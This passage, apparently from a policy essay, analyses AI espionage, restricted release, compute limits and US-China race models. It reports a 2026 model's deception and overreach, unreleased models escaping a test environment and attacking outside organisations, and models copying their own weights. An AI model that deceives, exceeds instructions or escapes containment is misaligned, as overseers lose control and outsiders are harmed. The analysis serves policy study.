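However, the fraction of discoveries that leak while they are still valuable could rise if research slows. Suppose a laboratory makes ten discoveries a month, each is valuable for six months, and each has a 5% chance of leaking in any month. About 26% leak while still valuable, or 2.6 a month. If research slows to half its speed everywhere, the laboratory makes five discoveries a month, but each may stay valuable for a year. About 46% then leak while still valuable, or 2.3 a month, which is only 13% fewer than before. If rivals don't slow down, they will make the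 laboratory's secrets obsolete sooner, and the reduction will be closer to half.

A foreign intelligence service may also keep the same budget and spend more of it on each remaining secret. If a compute limit leads a laboratory to dismiss researchers, they take what they know with them. RAND's experts rated former employees as a feasible route for every kind of attacker.

However, a slowdown gives a laboratory time to improve its security. Secure buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks can take years to set up, and in a fast race the most important discoveries may come before they are ready. If the laboratory in the example used the time to reduce the monthly chance of a leak from 5% to 2%, only about 21% of its secrets would leak within a year, or roughly one a month. That share would be lower than before the slowdown, but only because the laboratory had improved its security.

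Secrecy might also slow research less under a compute limit. If researchers already have to wait for chips, waiting an extra day for an answer from another compartment may delay them very little. This is true only if a lack of compute is holding the laboratory back. If researchers can make up for missing chips by thinking harder and sharing ideas, compartments would take away some of their best ways of doing so.

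The AI Futures Project would like regulators to steer companies towards progress that spreads less easily, such as huge collections of training tasks and methods that work only at large scale. A limit on total compute may steer them the other way, because it favours methods that work in small experiments, and a larger share of those might be explainable in a short conversation.

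## The record of research that runs ahead of release

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a model, an ability or a discovery from the public while continuing their research. These cases are the closest thing to a test of fast research with restricted release. They aren't a very good test of whether the policy protects secrets, because both companies seem to have worried less about spies than about what hackers might do with the models, or what the models might do by themselves.

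### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of users in spring 2026. The model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, defenders could use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The US government also restricted the model's deployment, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a 2026 paper by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

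Anthropic continued its own research with Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The other works against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack threatened any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

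By early August, Anthropic had also published a safety report on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sold Fable 5 to ordinary customers, so the public waited only months for a newer generation of Claude.

The wait matters less to defenders than how soon attackers can get an equally good model from someone else. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese models and models with downloadable weights trail the best American ones by about eight months. In August they expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left defenders about four months to prepare. Epoch AI estimates a lag of only about four months, which would mean the head start was already ending when the paper came out, but Epoch AI measured general ability rather than hacking.

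The Institute for Progress thinks that restricting American models reduces the risk only for a while. It estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that pace they triple in about eight months, so defenders would also need early access to each new model and would have to repair software faster each time.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI tried a narrower restriction. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, it rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI defines this as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, but at first only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers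 ahead of IPOs* (2026). This kind of restriction does little against distillation, because a rival can still collect the model's answers on everything else.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay and adds that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks.

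A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a danger to the staff who run it, so keeping it from customers solves only part of the problem. Jain acknowledged that development had to be safe inside the company as well as for users, but she didn't say in her statement whether OpenAI's researchers went on using GPT-6.1 Astra. Their work on this family of models clearly didn't stop for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*, so customers got a newer model about a month later than planned.

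OpenAI has since moved some way towards limiting research itself. On the day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, which is a full argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the rules. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already described safeguards that would guide the pace of its work, including more monitoring of models' written reasoning. OpenAI provides the most examples of restricted release, but it no longer seems to consider that sufficient.

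### The cryptographic findings

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government promptly and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said only that they had made the discoveries "in recent months", so outsiders can't tell how long the companies had kept them secret before the announcement.

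The secret will have to be kept for a good while longer. The weaknesses don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But they now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Organisations that take longer to switch will depend on the secret until they do.

A finding like this is harder to contain than a model. Someone who steals it can probably use it without the model that discovered it, and a rival may not need to steal it. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months of each other, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones. A third laboratory might find some too, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research.

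They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument against limiting compute in only one country, because such a limit could have delayed the American warning without delaying a foreign discovery. It is weaker against a limit that applies to everyone. It also counts against relying on secrecy, which gives only brief protection if others can soon make the same discovery.

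Adversaries learned from the announcement that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography people rely on today, and that these particular weaknesses are not in the post-quantum standards. The companies could have said nothing, but then other organisations would have had less reason to hurry.

It isn't clear whether the research continues. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* says the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause, but the companies did say they were adding safeguards to stop their models, internal as well as commercial, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards go further than restricting release because they restrict a kind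 of research.

### What restricted release protects

| What could go wrong | How it happens | Does restricted release prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival trains on the model's answers | Through customer accounts | Mostly, unless someone with access passes them on |
| A criminal uses a dangerous ability | Through customer accounts | Yes, until another developer offers a similar model |
| A state copies the weights | By hacking or with an insider's help | No |
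| A rival learns the methods | From spies, departing staff or careless talk | No |
| A rival learns that something is possible | From announcements and rumours | Only if the company keeps quiet |
| The model attacks outsiders by itself | By escaping from a test | No |

The Institute for Progress cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the US lead, nearly doubling it. American companies want the government's help against distillation, so they have a reason to give a high figure.

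Limiting misuse is the benefit the companies themselves emphasise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage.

A model without customers can perhaps run on fewer machines in fewer places, which would make its weights a little easier to guard, though not the methods used to build it.

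OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company tries to contain models in isolated environments during research, and to test and monitor them closely once its staff use them. Restricting release affects only the last stage, and two of the year's best-known problems began before it. One was GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour. The other was in July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

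OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability. According to the Institute for Progress, the models found ways to communicate, exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages and shared the flaws they had discovered. OpenAI could shut them down because their weights were still on its servers. The paper warns that models may soon be able to copy their own weights to other machines, which would allow weights to leak without a spy.

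Restricted release also leaves a laboratory free to use its best models to develop the next ones, which makes each unreleased model a better target for thieves. The Institute for Progress expects that if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, foreign adversaries will make stealing its weights a priority, because they could use the model to train its successors themselves.

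### Few cases and little disclosure

Nobody outside the companies can say whether anyone stole secrets in these cases. The Institute for Progress writes that well-resourced, state-backed attackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't currently stop them. A spy might have copied Mythos Preview's weights in the spring without Anthropic finding out.

The companies also decide much of what the public learns. California and New York require large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how these apply to models they use internally. But the Institute for Progress points out that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. A theft with no victim outside the company would be even easier to keep quiet.

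Rivals' progress is a poor substitute for this missing information. Fist and colleagues expected, based on the usual lag, that a Chinese company would match Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. A match at that time wouldn't be evidence of theft, because it would fit the usual lag. It wouldn't be evidence of good security either, because stolen methods may already have shortened that lag.

The delays were also too short to test the policy in its strong form, in which a laboratory stays a year or more ahead of what it sells. A month or two leaves little time for secrets to build up or for a foreign laboratory to use stolen ones. A fairer test would need several laboratories with long delays, others with short ones, and reliable records of what information left each one.

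### Spreading existing abilities and managing automated research

The Institute for Progress wants people to get the benefits of existing AI quickly, but restricted release delays them. Unlike supporters of full speed, the institute is prepared to hold back some research.

Fist and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to the July letter from employees of AI companies. They think the evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks is fairly good. On an open problem in AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models achieved an improvement of 97% in the time two human researchers took to achieve 23%. In August, the evidence that this speeds up AI progress overall seemed much weaker to them. Anthropic's tests suggested a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up.

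If progress does become much faster, they worry that dangerous abilities, especially in biology, will arrive before anyone can build defences, and that companies will lose control of their models. They also worry that a company whose internal models are far ahead of everyone else's could gain great economic power or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. This last concern counts against restricted release in particular, and it resembles Kokotajlo's objection.

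Fist and colleagues propose that the government work out in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. They don't think present conditions justify such a step, and they add that even "paced" research might improve AI much faster than today's research does.

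Limiting compute for the riskiest research while releasing models faster could reduce the risk of espionage more than restricting release would. Less compute for that research should mean fewer new secrets, and faster release keeps internal models closer to public ones. But faster release also gives rivals more to distil. The Institute for Progress would respond by having companies share intelligence and adopt common safeguards, and by tightening chip controls, because rivals with fewer chips would be limited to smaller models, which benefit less from copying a very large one. Until a company crosses the threshold for limiting compute, its research continues at full speed and secrets accumulate as before.

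The thresholds may also be hard to apply. One example in the paper, which is illustrative and not a proposal, is an AI system that develops an efficient attack on a widely used encryption system such as RSA or AES. The December findings might come close to that. The companies have kept the details secret, so outsiders can't judge, and any decision would rest with the officials and companies who know them.

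The paper's security proposals focus on model weights, which it calls the "crown jewels". It recommends that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, agree on guidelines for protecting weights at RAND's security levels four and five, which are meant to stop attacks by states. It also recommends that they build a trial data centre to that standard in a government facility. A company could move an especially sensitive model there if necessary, and evaluators could test dangerous models with less risk of an escape.

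The paper cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small trial facility and $277 million to $345 million for a full-sized one. Even the full-sized facility would cost under 1% of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. RAND is highly confident that such a facility could keep weights and algorithms secret for five years using chips already on sale. But the facility would be for running finished models, so it would do little to protect methods that researchers develop elsewhere. No commercial AI data centre is close to the fifth security level today.

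The paper's advice on research methods is less specific. It recommends that the FBI, the NSA and the CIA track spies who target AI companies, and help the companies compartmentalize information, watch for intruders and feed false information to thieves. It also recommends that companies publish more about what drives AI progress, including how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. The Institute for Progress thinks publishing the general science would reveal little, because leading companies in both the United States and China already know it well, but the Institute would keep some of the newest breakthroughs secret.

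Protecting weights can also conflict with enforcing limits on research. The paper recommends building a second kind of data centre, with equipment that would let outsiders verify what the chips are doing. These centres would be kept separate from the most secure kind, because some verification devices could give thieves another way in. An international compute limit might need such devices in many data centres, so enforcing it could make some of the remaining secrets easier to steal.

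## Calculations of what a thief gains when research slows

Nobody can measure how much less spies would take if research slowed down, but a simple model can show what the answer depends on. The model below is an illustration with assumed inputs.

### A leader and a thief

A leading country improves its methods by g orders of magnitude a year. Its rival steals a fraction f of those improvements and adds p orders of magnitude a year from its own research. The two sources simply add up, so if both countries start level, after T years:

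leader's progress = g × T

rival's progress = (f × g + p) × T

Suppose g is 1, so the leader's methods get ten times better every year, and p is 0.3, so the rival alone would make its methods twice as good every year. Let f be 0.47, the AI Futures Project's rough guess for research on a guarded site whose staff may go home. After three years, in orders of magnitude:

| Policy | Leader has | Rival steals | Rival has | Lead |
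|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast research | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Leader alone halves its speed | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 |
| Both halve their speed | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

RAND warned that stolen methods could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary. In this example, the rival would need 4.7 years of its own research to match what it steals from a fast leader in three years. If the leader slows down, that figure falls by about half, to 2.4 years, which is consistent with the espionage argument.

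But a leader that slows alone gives up 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the rival loses only 0.7. The lead is

lead = [(1 − f) × g − p] × T

so as long as f is below 1 and stays the same, any reduction in g shrinks the lead. With these inputs the leader can slow by about 43% before the rival draws level, and halving its speed goes slightly too far. If f were 1, the leader would have no secrets to lose and slowing down would cost it nothing relative to the rival.

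When both countries slow down, the lead in orders of magnitude halves, but the lead in time stays at about eight months. This is close to the estimate Kyle Chan gave the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, that China's best models trail American ones by "several months or more". The match is partly luck, because the real gap also reflects differences in chips.

For containment, the rival's total matters more than the lead. If an ability needs 10^26 operations at the start, the rival needs only about 5 × 10^23 after three years of fast research, compared with 2.5 × 10^24 if the leader alone slows and 7 × 10^24 if both slow. The rival could build the model in a training run below 10^24 operations, the threshold that MIRI has proposed, only in the fast case. A terrorist group or a small covert project does little research of its own, so its p is close to zero. A leader that halves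 its speed then roughly halves such a group's total, measured in orders of magnitude, and doesn't have to worry that the group will overtake it.

### Adding restricted release

Suppose the leader does its research at full speed but restricts release, so that the models the public can use contain only 1.0 of its 3.0 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains. The rival has stolen its way to 2.3 and can use all of it, which makes its methods about 20 times as efficient as those behind the models available to ordinary companies, hospitals and most defenders. The restriction therefore holds back everyone except the leader and the rival. This is the most serious problem that espionage poses for fast research with restricted release.

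If the leader instead halves its speed and releases everything, the public has 1.5 and the rival 1.6, which is nearly equal. If both countries slow down, the public is ahead of the rival, with 1.5 against 1.2. (Releasing everything would also give the rival more to distil, which the model ignores.)

The comparison makes restricted release look a little worse than it is, for two reasons. First, a laboratory can give its best model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and those defenders would have the full 3.0. Second, the rival needs chips to turn methods into models. If it has a ninth of the leader's compute, its advantage over the public falls from a factor of 20 to a little over 2.

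### Changing the leak fraction and the rival's own research

Whether a leader loses its lead by halving its speed depends on the inputs. The next table shows the lead after three years, using three values of p and the AI Futures Project's three guesses for f.

| Leak fraction f | Rival's own research p | Fast research | Leader alone halves | Both halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
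| 0.14 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.14 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.47 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.47 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.7 | under 0.1 |
| 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | under 0.1 |
| 0.67 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

A leader that slows alone stays ahead in four of the nine cases, including all three in which the rival does little research. Fast research gives the leader its largest lead wherever it stays ahead. In the last row, the rival overtakes the leader even when the leader researches at full speed, and the leader falls least far behind when both slow down.

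Kokotajlo's view that the United States has little to lose by slowing down fits a high f and a low p. With f at 0.8 and p at 0.1, halving alone sets the leader back by only 0.3, but that is enough to erase its whole lead.

Who is ahead depends on f and the ratio of p to g, not on the size of g alone. RAND's report puts the yearly gain from better methods at about threefold, which makes g roughly 0.5. If the rival's own research is slower in the same proportion, every number in the table halves and the order of the policies stays the same.

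A slowdown might also change f. At half speed, the leader stays level with the rival if better security lowers f from 0.47 to 0.40. To keep its eight-month lead, it must lower f to 0.17, close to the AI Futures Project's guess for a site that researchers are not allowed to leave. If spies instead concentrate on the remaining secrets and f rises to 0.6, the rival steals 0.9 orders of magnitude, so the slowdown reduces theft by about a third rather than half.

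### Discoveries that both sides make

The model assumes that everything the rival steals is new to it, which can't be quite right. When only the leader slows, the rival ends up ahead in the model and still steals as much as before. That could happen only if the rival's own discoveries were all different from the leader's.

Suppose instead that the leader also makes every discovery the rival makes. A rival that stole a random 47% of the leader's methods would already have 47% of what its own researchers find, so only the other 53% of their findings would add anything.

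Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, takes a different approach, in which the rival closes a fixed share of its distance to the leader each month, in addition to doing its own research. As the distance shrinks, the rival has less left to copy. With constant speeds, the gap between the two countries changes at this rate:

change in gap = g − p − δ × gap

If the leader's research speed, g, is greater than the speed of the rival's own research, p, the gap settles at (g − p)/δ, where δ is the speed at which methods spread. This gap is above zero, so the leader stays ahead however quickly its methods leak.

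The table below applies both ideas to the original inputs. The version based on Gan's equation sets δ so that fast research gives the same result as in the simple model.

| Policy | Leader | Rival, simple addition | Rival, theft depends on the gap | Rival, complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast research | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Leader alone halves | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Both halve | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

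The leader now stays ahead when it slows alone, but its lead shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2 in Gan's version and from 1.1 to 0.3 with complete overlap. Slowing alone also reduces theft more in Gan's version, where the rival steals about 70% less because the leader has fewer methods that the rival lacks.

The thief's gain probably falls between these versions and simple addition. Two laboratories with equally good models may each know things the other doesn't, so a thief who has caught up can still find something worth taking.

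The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case of overlap between what spies stole and what a country's own scientists would have discovered. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what that history might mean for AI, quotes David Holloway's estimate that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, two to three years later than they did. Holloway has also put the saving at one to two years. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, though they certainly spared themselves a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this is too sceptical, since checking a design should be easier than inventing one. But Holloway, Gordin and the essay all agree that the spies mostly delivered things Soviet scientists would soon have worked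 out, so adding theft to the Soviet Union's own research would exaggerate what it gained.

### Why chips change the value of a stolen method

Pilz and colleagues illustrate their access and performance effects with the cost of image recognition. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a system that classified images from a standard test set with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, thanks to better methods and cheaper hardware. Many more people could then afford such a system (the access effect), but someone with $1,000 to spend could train a better one (the performance effect).

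So when a method leaks, a thief with few chips usually gets abilities that the leader already had, while the leader can use the same method to reach new ones. The ninefold American advantage in compute that Parrack estimates is worth about 0.95 orders of magnitude. Adding this to the lead in the simple model gives the American advantage in effective compute after three years:

- 44-fold with fast research
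- 7-fold if the United States alone halves its research speed
- 20-fold if both countries do

This calculation assumes that the slowdown does not reduce the number of chips and that both countries add compute at the same rate. Cutting total compute fivefold, which is roughly what it takes to halve the speed of human researchers, would reduce the United States' ninefold advantage in chips to less than twofold. After three years, it would have only about 1.4 times as much effective compute as China. This is a strong reason for a country that slows alone to cap only its research compute.

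Methods that work best at large scale make an advantage in chips more valuable. If a stolen method scales as the transformer does, a rival with a ninth of the leader's compute gets less than half of the leader's gain from it, a loss of about 0.36 orders of magnitude. If one of the methods the rival steals scales this way, a leader that slows alone would be back in front, with 1.5 orders of magnitude to the rival's 1.2 or so.

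Pilz and colleagues also describe situations where having more chips helps less. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better method now helps only developers who have not reached that level. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar limit. If a stolen method lets a rival design a toxin, the leader's better model may not be able to find a cure. Where defence is easier, as it may be in computer security, the leader can make up for this limit by running more copies of its models.

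*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reaches a more optimistic conclusion based on the American advantage in chips. It estimates that advantage at about tenfold, or one to two years, and argues that methods spread between the two countries too quickly to have much effect on who is ahead. The safety rules under discussion at the time would add perhaps 1% or 2% to the cost of training, and a 2% increase would reduce the advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. That seems right for rules about testing and disclosure, but it doesn't show that a real slowdown would have so small an effect. In the simple model, halving research speed alone reduces the leader's lead by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, roughly 90 times the reduction from the post's 2%.

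### Slowing alone and slowing together

Gan's full model, which includes compute growth and AI that speeds up research, follows the two countries from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The rival starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because it would run out of the leader's methods to adopt and then have to rely on its own research. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements.

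These two figures are consistent only if the rival initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader. In a simpler calculation with constant speeds, the share ranges from 58% if the real lead is eight months to 94% if it is four. The rival's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of ability, so the leader can slow down a great deal before the rival overtakes it. The leader normally uses half its compute for research, but a little under 1% would be enough to stay ahead. If it uses 0.5% for research and 25% for safety, the rival overtakes it after about 20 months.

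In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months while continuing safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both countries pause for twelve months, it falls to 27%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the chance to 7%, but a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead after twelve months.

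These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions that the leader's development at full speed carries a 75% risk and that the danger ends everywhere as soon as either country finishes. If the slower country's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tested a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay before a laboratory may use a new model for research. Both make the leader's programme safer, but they slow the leader mostly towards the end, when AI is very capable and dangerous and the rival can catch up. If the rival is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, and the delay raises it to 87%.

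Improving security helps the leader more than slowing the growth of the rival's research capacity. Halving the speed at which methods spread adds 2.9 months to the time the rival needs to catch up, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Gan doesn't account for how difficult or expensive either measure would be, and preventing half of all leaks might be much harder than halving that growth.

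Similar problems arise among companies in one country. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that when one laboratory adopts the slower pace that would suit them all, its competitors slow only part of the way to that pace. Halving the share of compute used for research also delays the final stage by only about four months, from 18 months to 22, partly because the laboratories keep adding chips.

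Rivals sometimes have reason to slow down without an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome and they hold back. At risk levels in between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

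They find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before the other responds. This is another problem for restricted release, because a country that keeps its best models inside its laboratories can't easily show its rival that it has slowed down.

Even a formal agreement becomes harder to maintain if the number of chips keeps growing. In Gan's model of a joint pause, a rival that secretly restarted its research on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it restarted after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. Inspectors would have to detect cheating faster and faster, which costs more. In Gan's main example, both countries find this worth paying for until about month 19. If monitoring costs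 half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to month 11. By the same logic, limiting the growth of compute would help an agreement last, apart from its effect on research.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Gan's results suggest that this view overstates what a pause of a few months would require, but is about right for a pause that lasts years.

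### Does a lead make research safer?

Some people want a lead for political reasons. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules and norms. Another argument is that a country far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. If that is true, a one-sided slowdown is dangerous because it shrinks the lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical version of this argument. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team dislikes another team's success. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

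If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses

safety = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to compete. To win, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than the size of the lead. With a large lead, that means accepting such a high risk of disaster that it prefers to lose. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If theft halves the lead, safety falls to 0.25. If the discovery of the theft also raises enmity to 0.75, it falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

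*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to argue that spying on AI laboratories probably makes a catastrophe more likely, whoever benefits from it. Spying narrows the lead, gives the teams more information about each other (which usually increases the danger in the model) and makes them more hostile. The exposure in 1946 of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons.

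One reader of the essay replied that if secrecy works, the leader can't know that it is leading. The secrecy that protects a lead tends to hide the rival's progress as well, so even a country with a large lead might cautiously assume that its rival is level and spend as little on safety as it would in a close race.

A large lead can also make the country behind more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, that state takes the risk only if it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and the danger then falls when it catches up. A country that has stolen nearly half of its rival's progress might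 well be capable enough to cut corners in this way.

A little experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, which raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and players became less careful after their opponent took a risk. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis, after the preregistered predictions failed. The effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Governments may behave quite differently from people playing a short game.

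Trying to gain a lead can also do harm, even if having one is useful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would promote secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A race might also lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and the final stage would take 69 months instead of 18. This complete leakage makes the laboratories safer because it removes the reason to race. Gan notes that real publication would be slower and less complete, and that it would help foreign rivals.

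A lead also improves safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. After three years of fast research in the simple model, a leader that stops has about 28 months before the rival catches up through its own research. If the rival can keep stealing the methods it doesn't have yet, as in Gan's equation, the leader has about 15 months. It has exactly as long after three years in which both countries work at half speed, provided the rival stays at half speed. Wanting time to be careful is therefore no reason to prefer fast research to a joint slowdown that holds. But if the rival secretly returns to full speed when the leader stops, the 15 months shrink to about nine.

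## Scenario plans that restrict chips or restrict research

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI down together, they could stop adding chips, hold back new methods, or do some of both. Inspectors can count chips more easily than new methods, which are also far easier to steal. If countries keep building chips and the agreement then collapses, AI could advance much faster than before.

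### More chips and slower methods

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it rather than predicting it. Larsen, a co-author, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

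Companies keep adding chips throughout the scenario. According to Forethought, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. Governments meanwhile try to hold back new methods, so that most of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs.

The authors prefer this mix partly because governments can guard chips, whereas methods leak. They also think extra chips make AI safer. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which lets people check it. A future model might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that nobody can read, and reach the same ability with less compute. Developers with plenty of chips can keep using models that reason in words, even though they are less efficient.

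The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* separates the data centres where companies train models and run experiments from those that only serve customers. American and Chinese monitors record what happens in the research centres, and anyone may ask to see nearly all the records. The outgoing connection carries only about a megabyte a second, and people bid to use it, so nobody can quickly copy out a model's weights.

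Publication should also slow research, because a company earns little from a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. This effect may be weak, because researchers like to publish and a company that lets them can attract better ones. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant reported that an author had accepted this point on a podcast and agreed that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

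Another participant doubted that regulators could slow progress on methods by more than a factor of two. In their example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset, and academics notice that its model has become subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it.

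Scale-dependent methods make the regulators' job even harder. Forethought points out that such methods become more obvious as training runs grow, and that the largest runs in the plan grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. If a method cuts compute by a factor of 3 at 10^26 operations, and its advantage grows as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would cut compute by a factor of 300 or more at 10^32. This estimate extrapolates many orders of magnitude from measurements on tiny models, but even a much weaker effect would make it hard to keep people from noticing the method.

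### The share of progress that would leak

One of Plan A's authors estimated how much of all AI progress would reach covert projects, counting both better methods and larger training runs. They assumed that each contributes half of the progress, and that methods leak at the rates the group had already guessed for its three sets of rules. The benefit of larger training runs is stored in the model weights, so it leaks only if someone steals the weights.

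share of progress that leaks = ½ × share of methods that leak + ½ × share of weights that leak

| Rules | Methods that leak | Weights that leak | All progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
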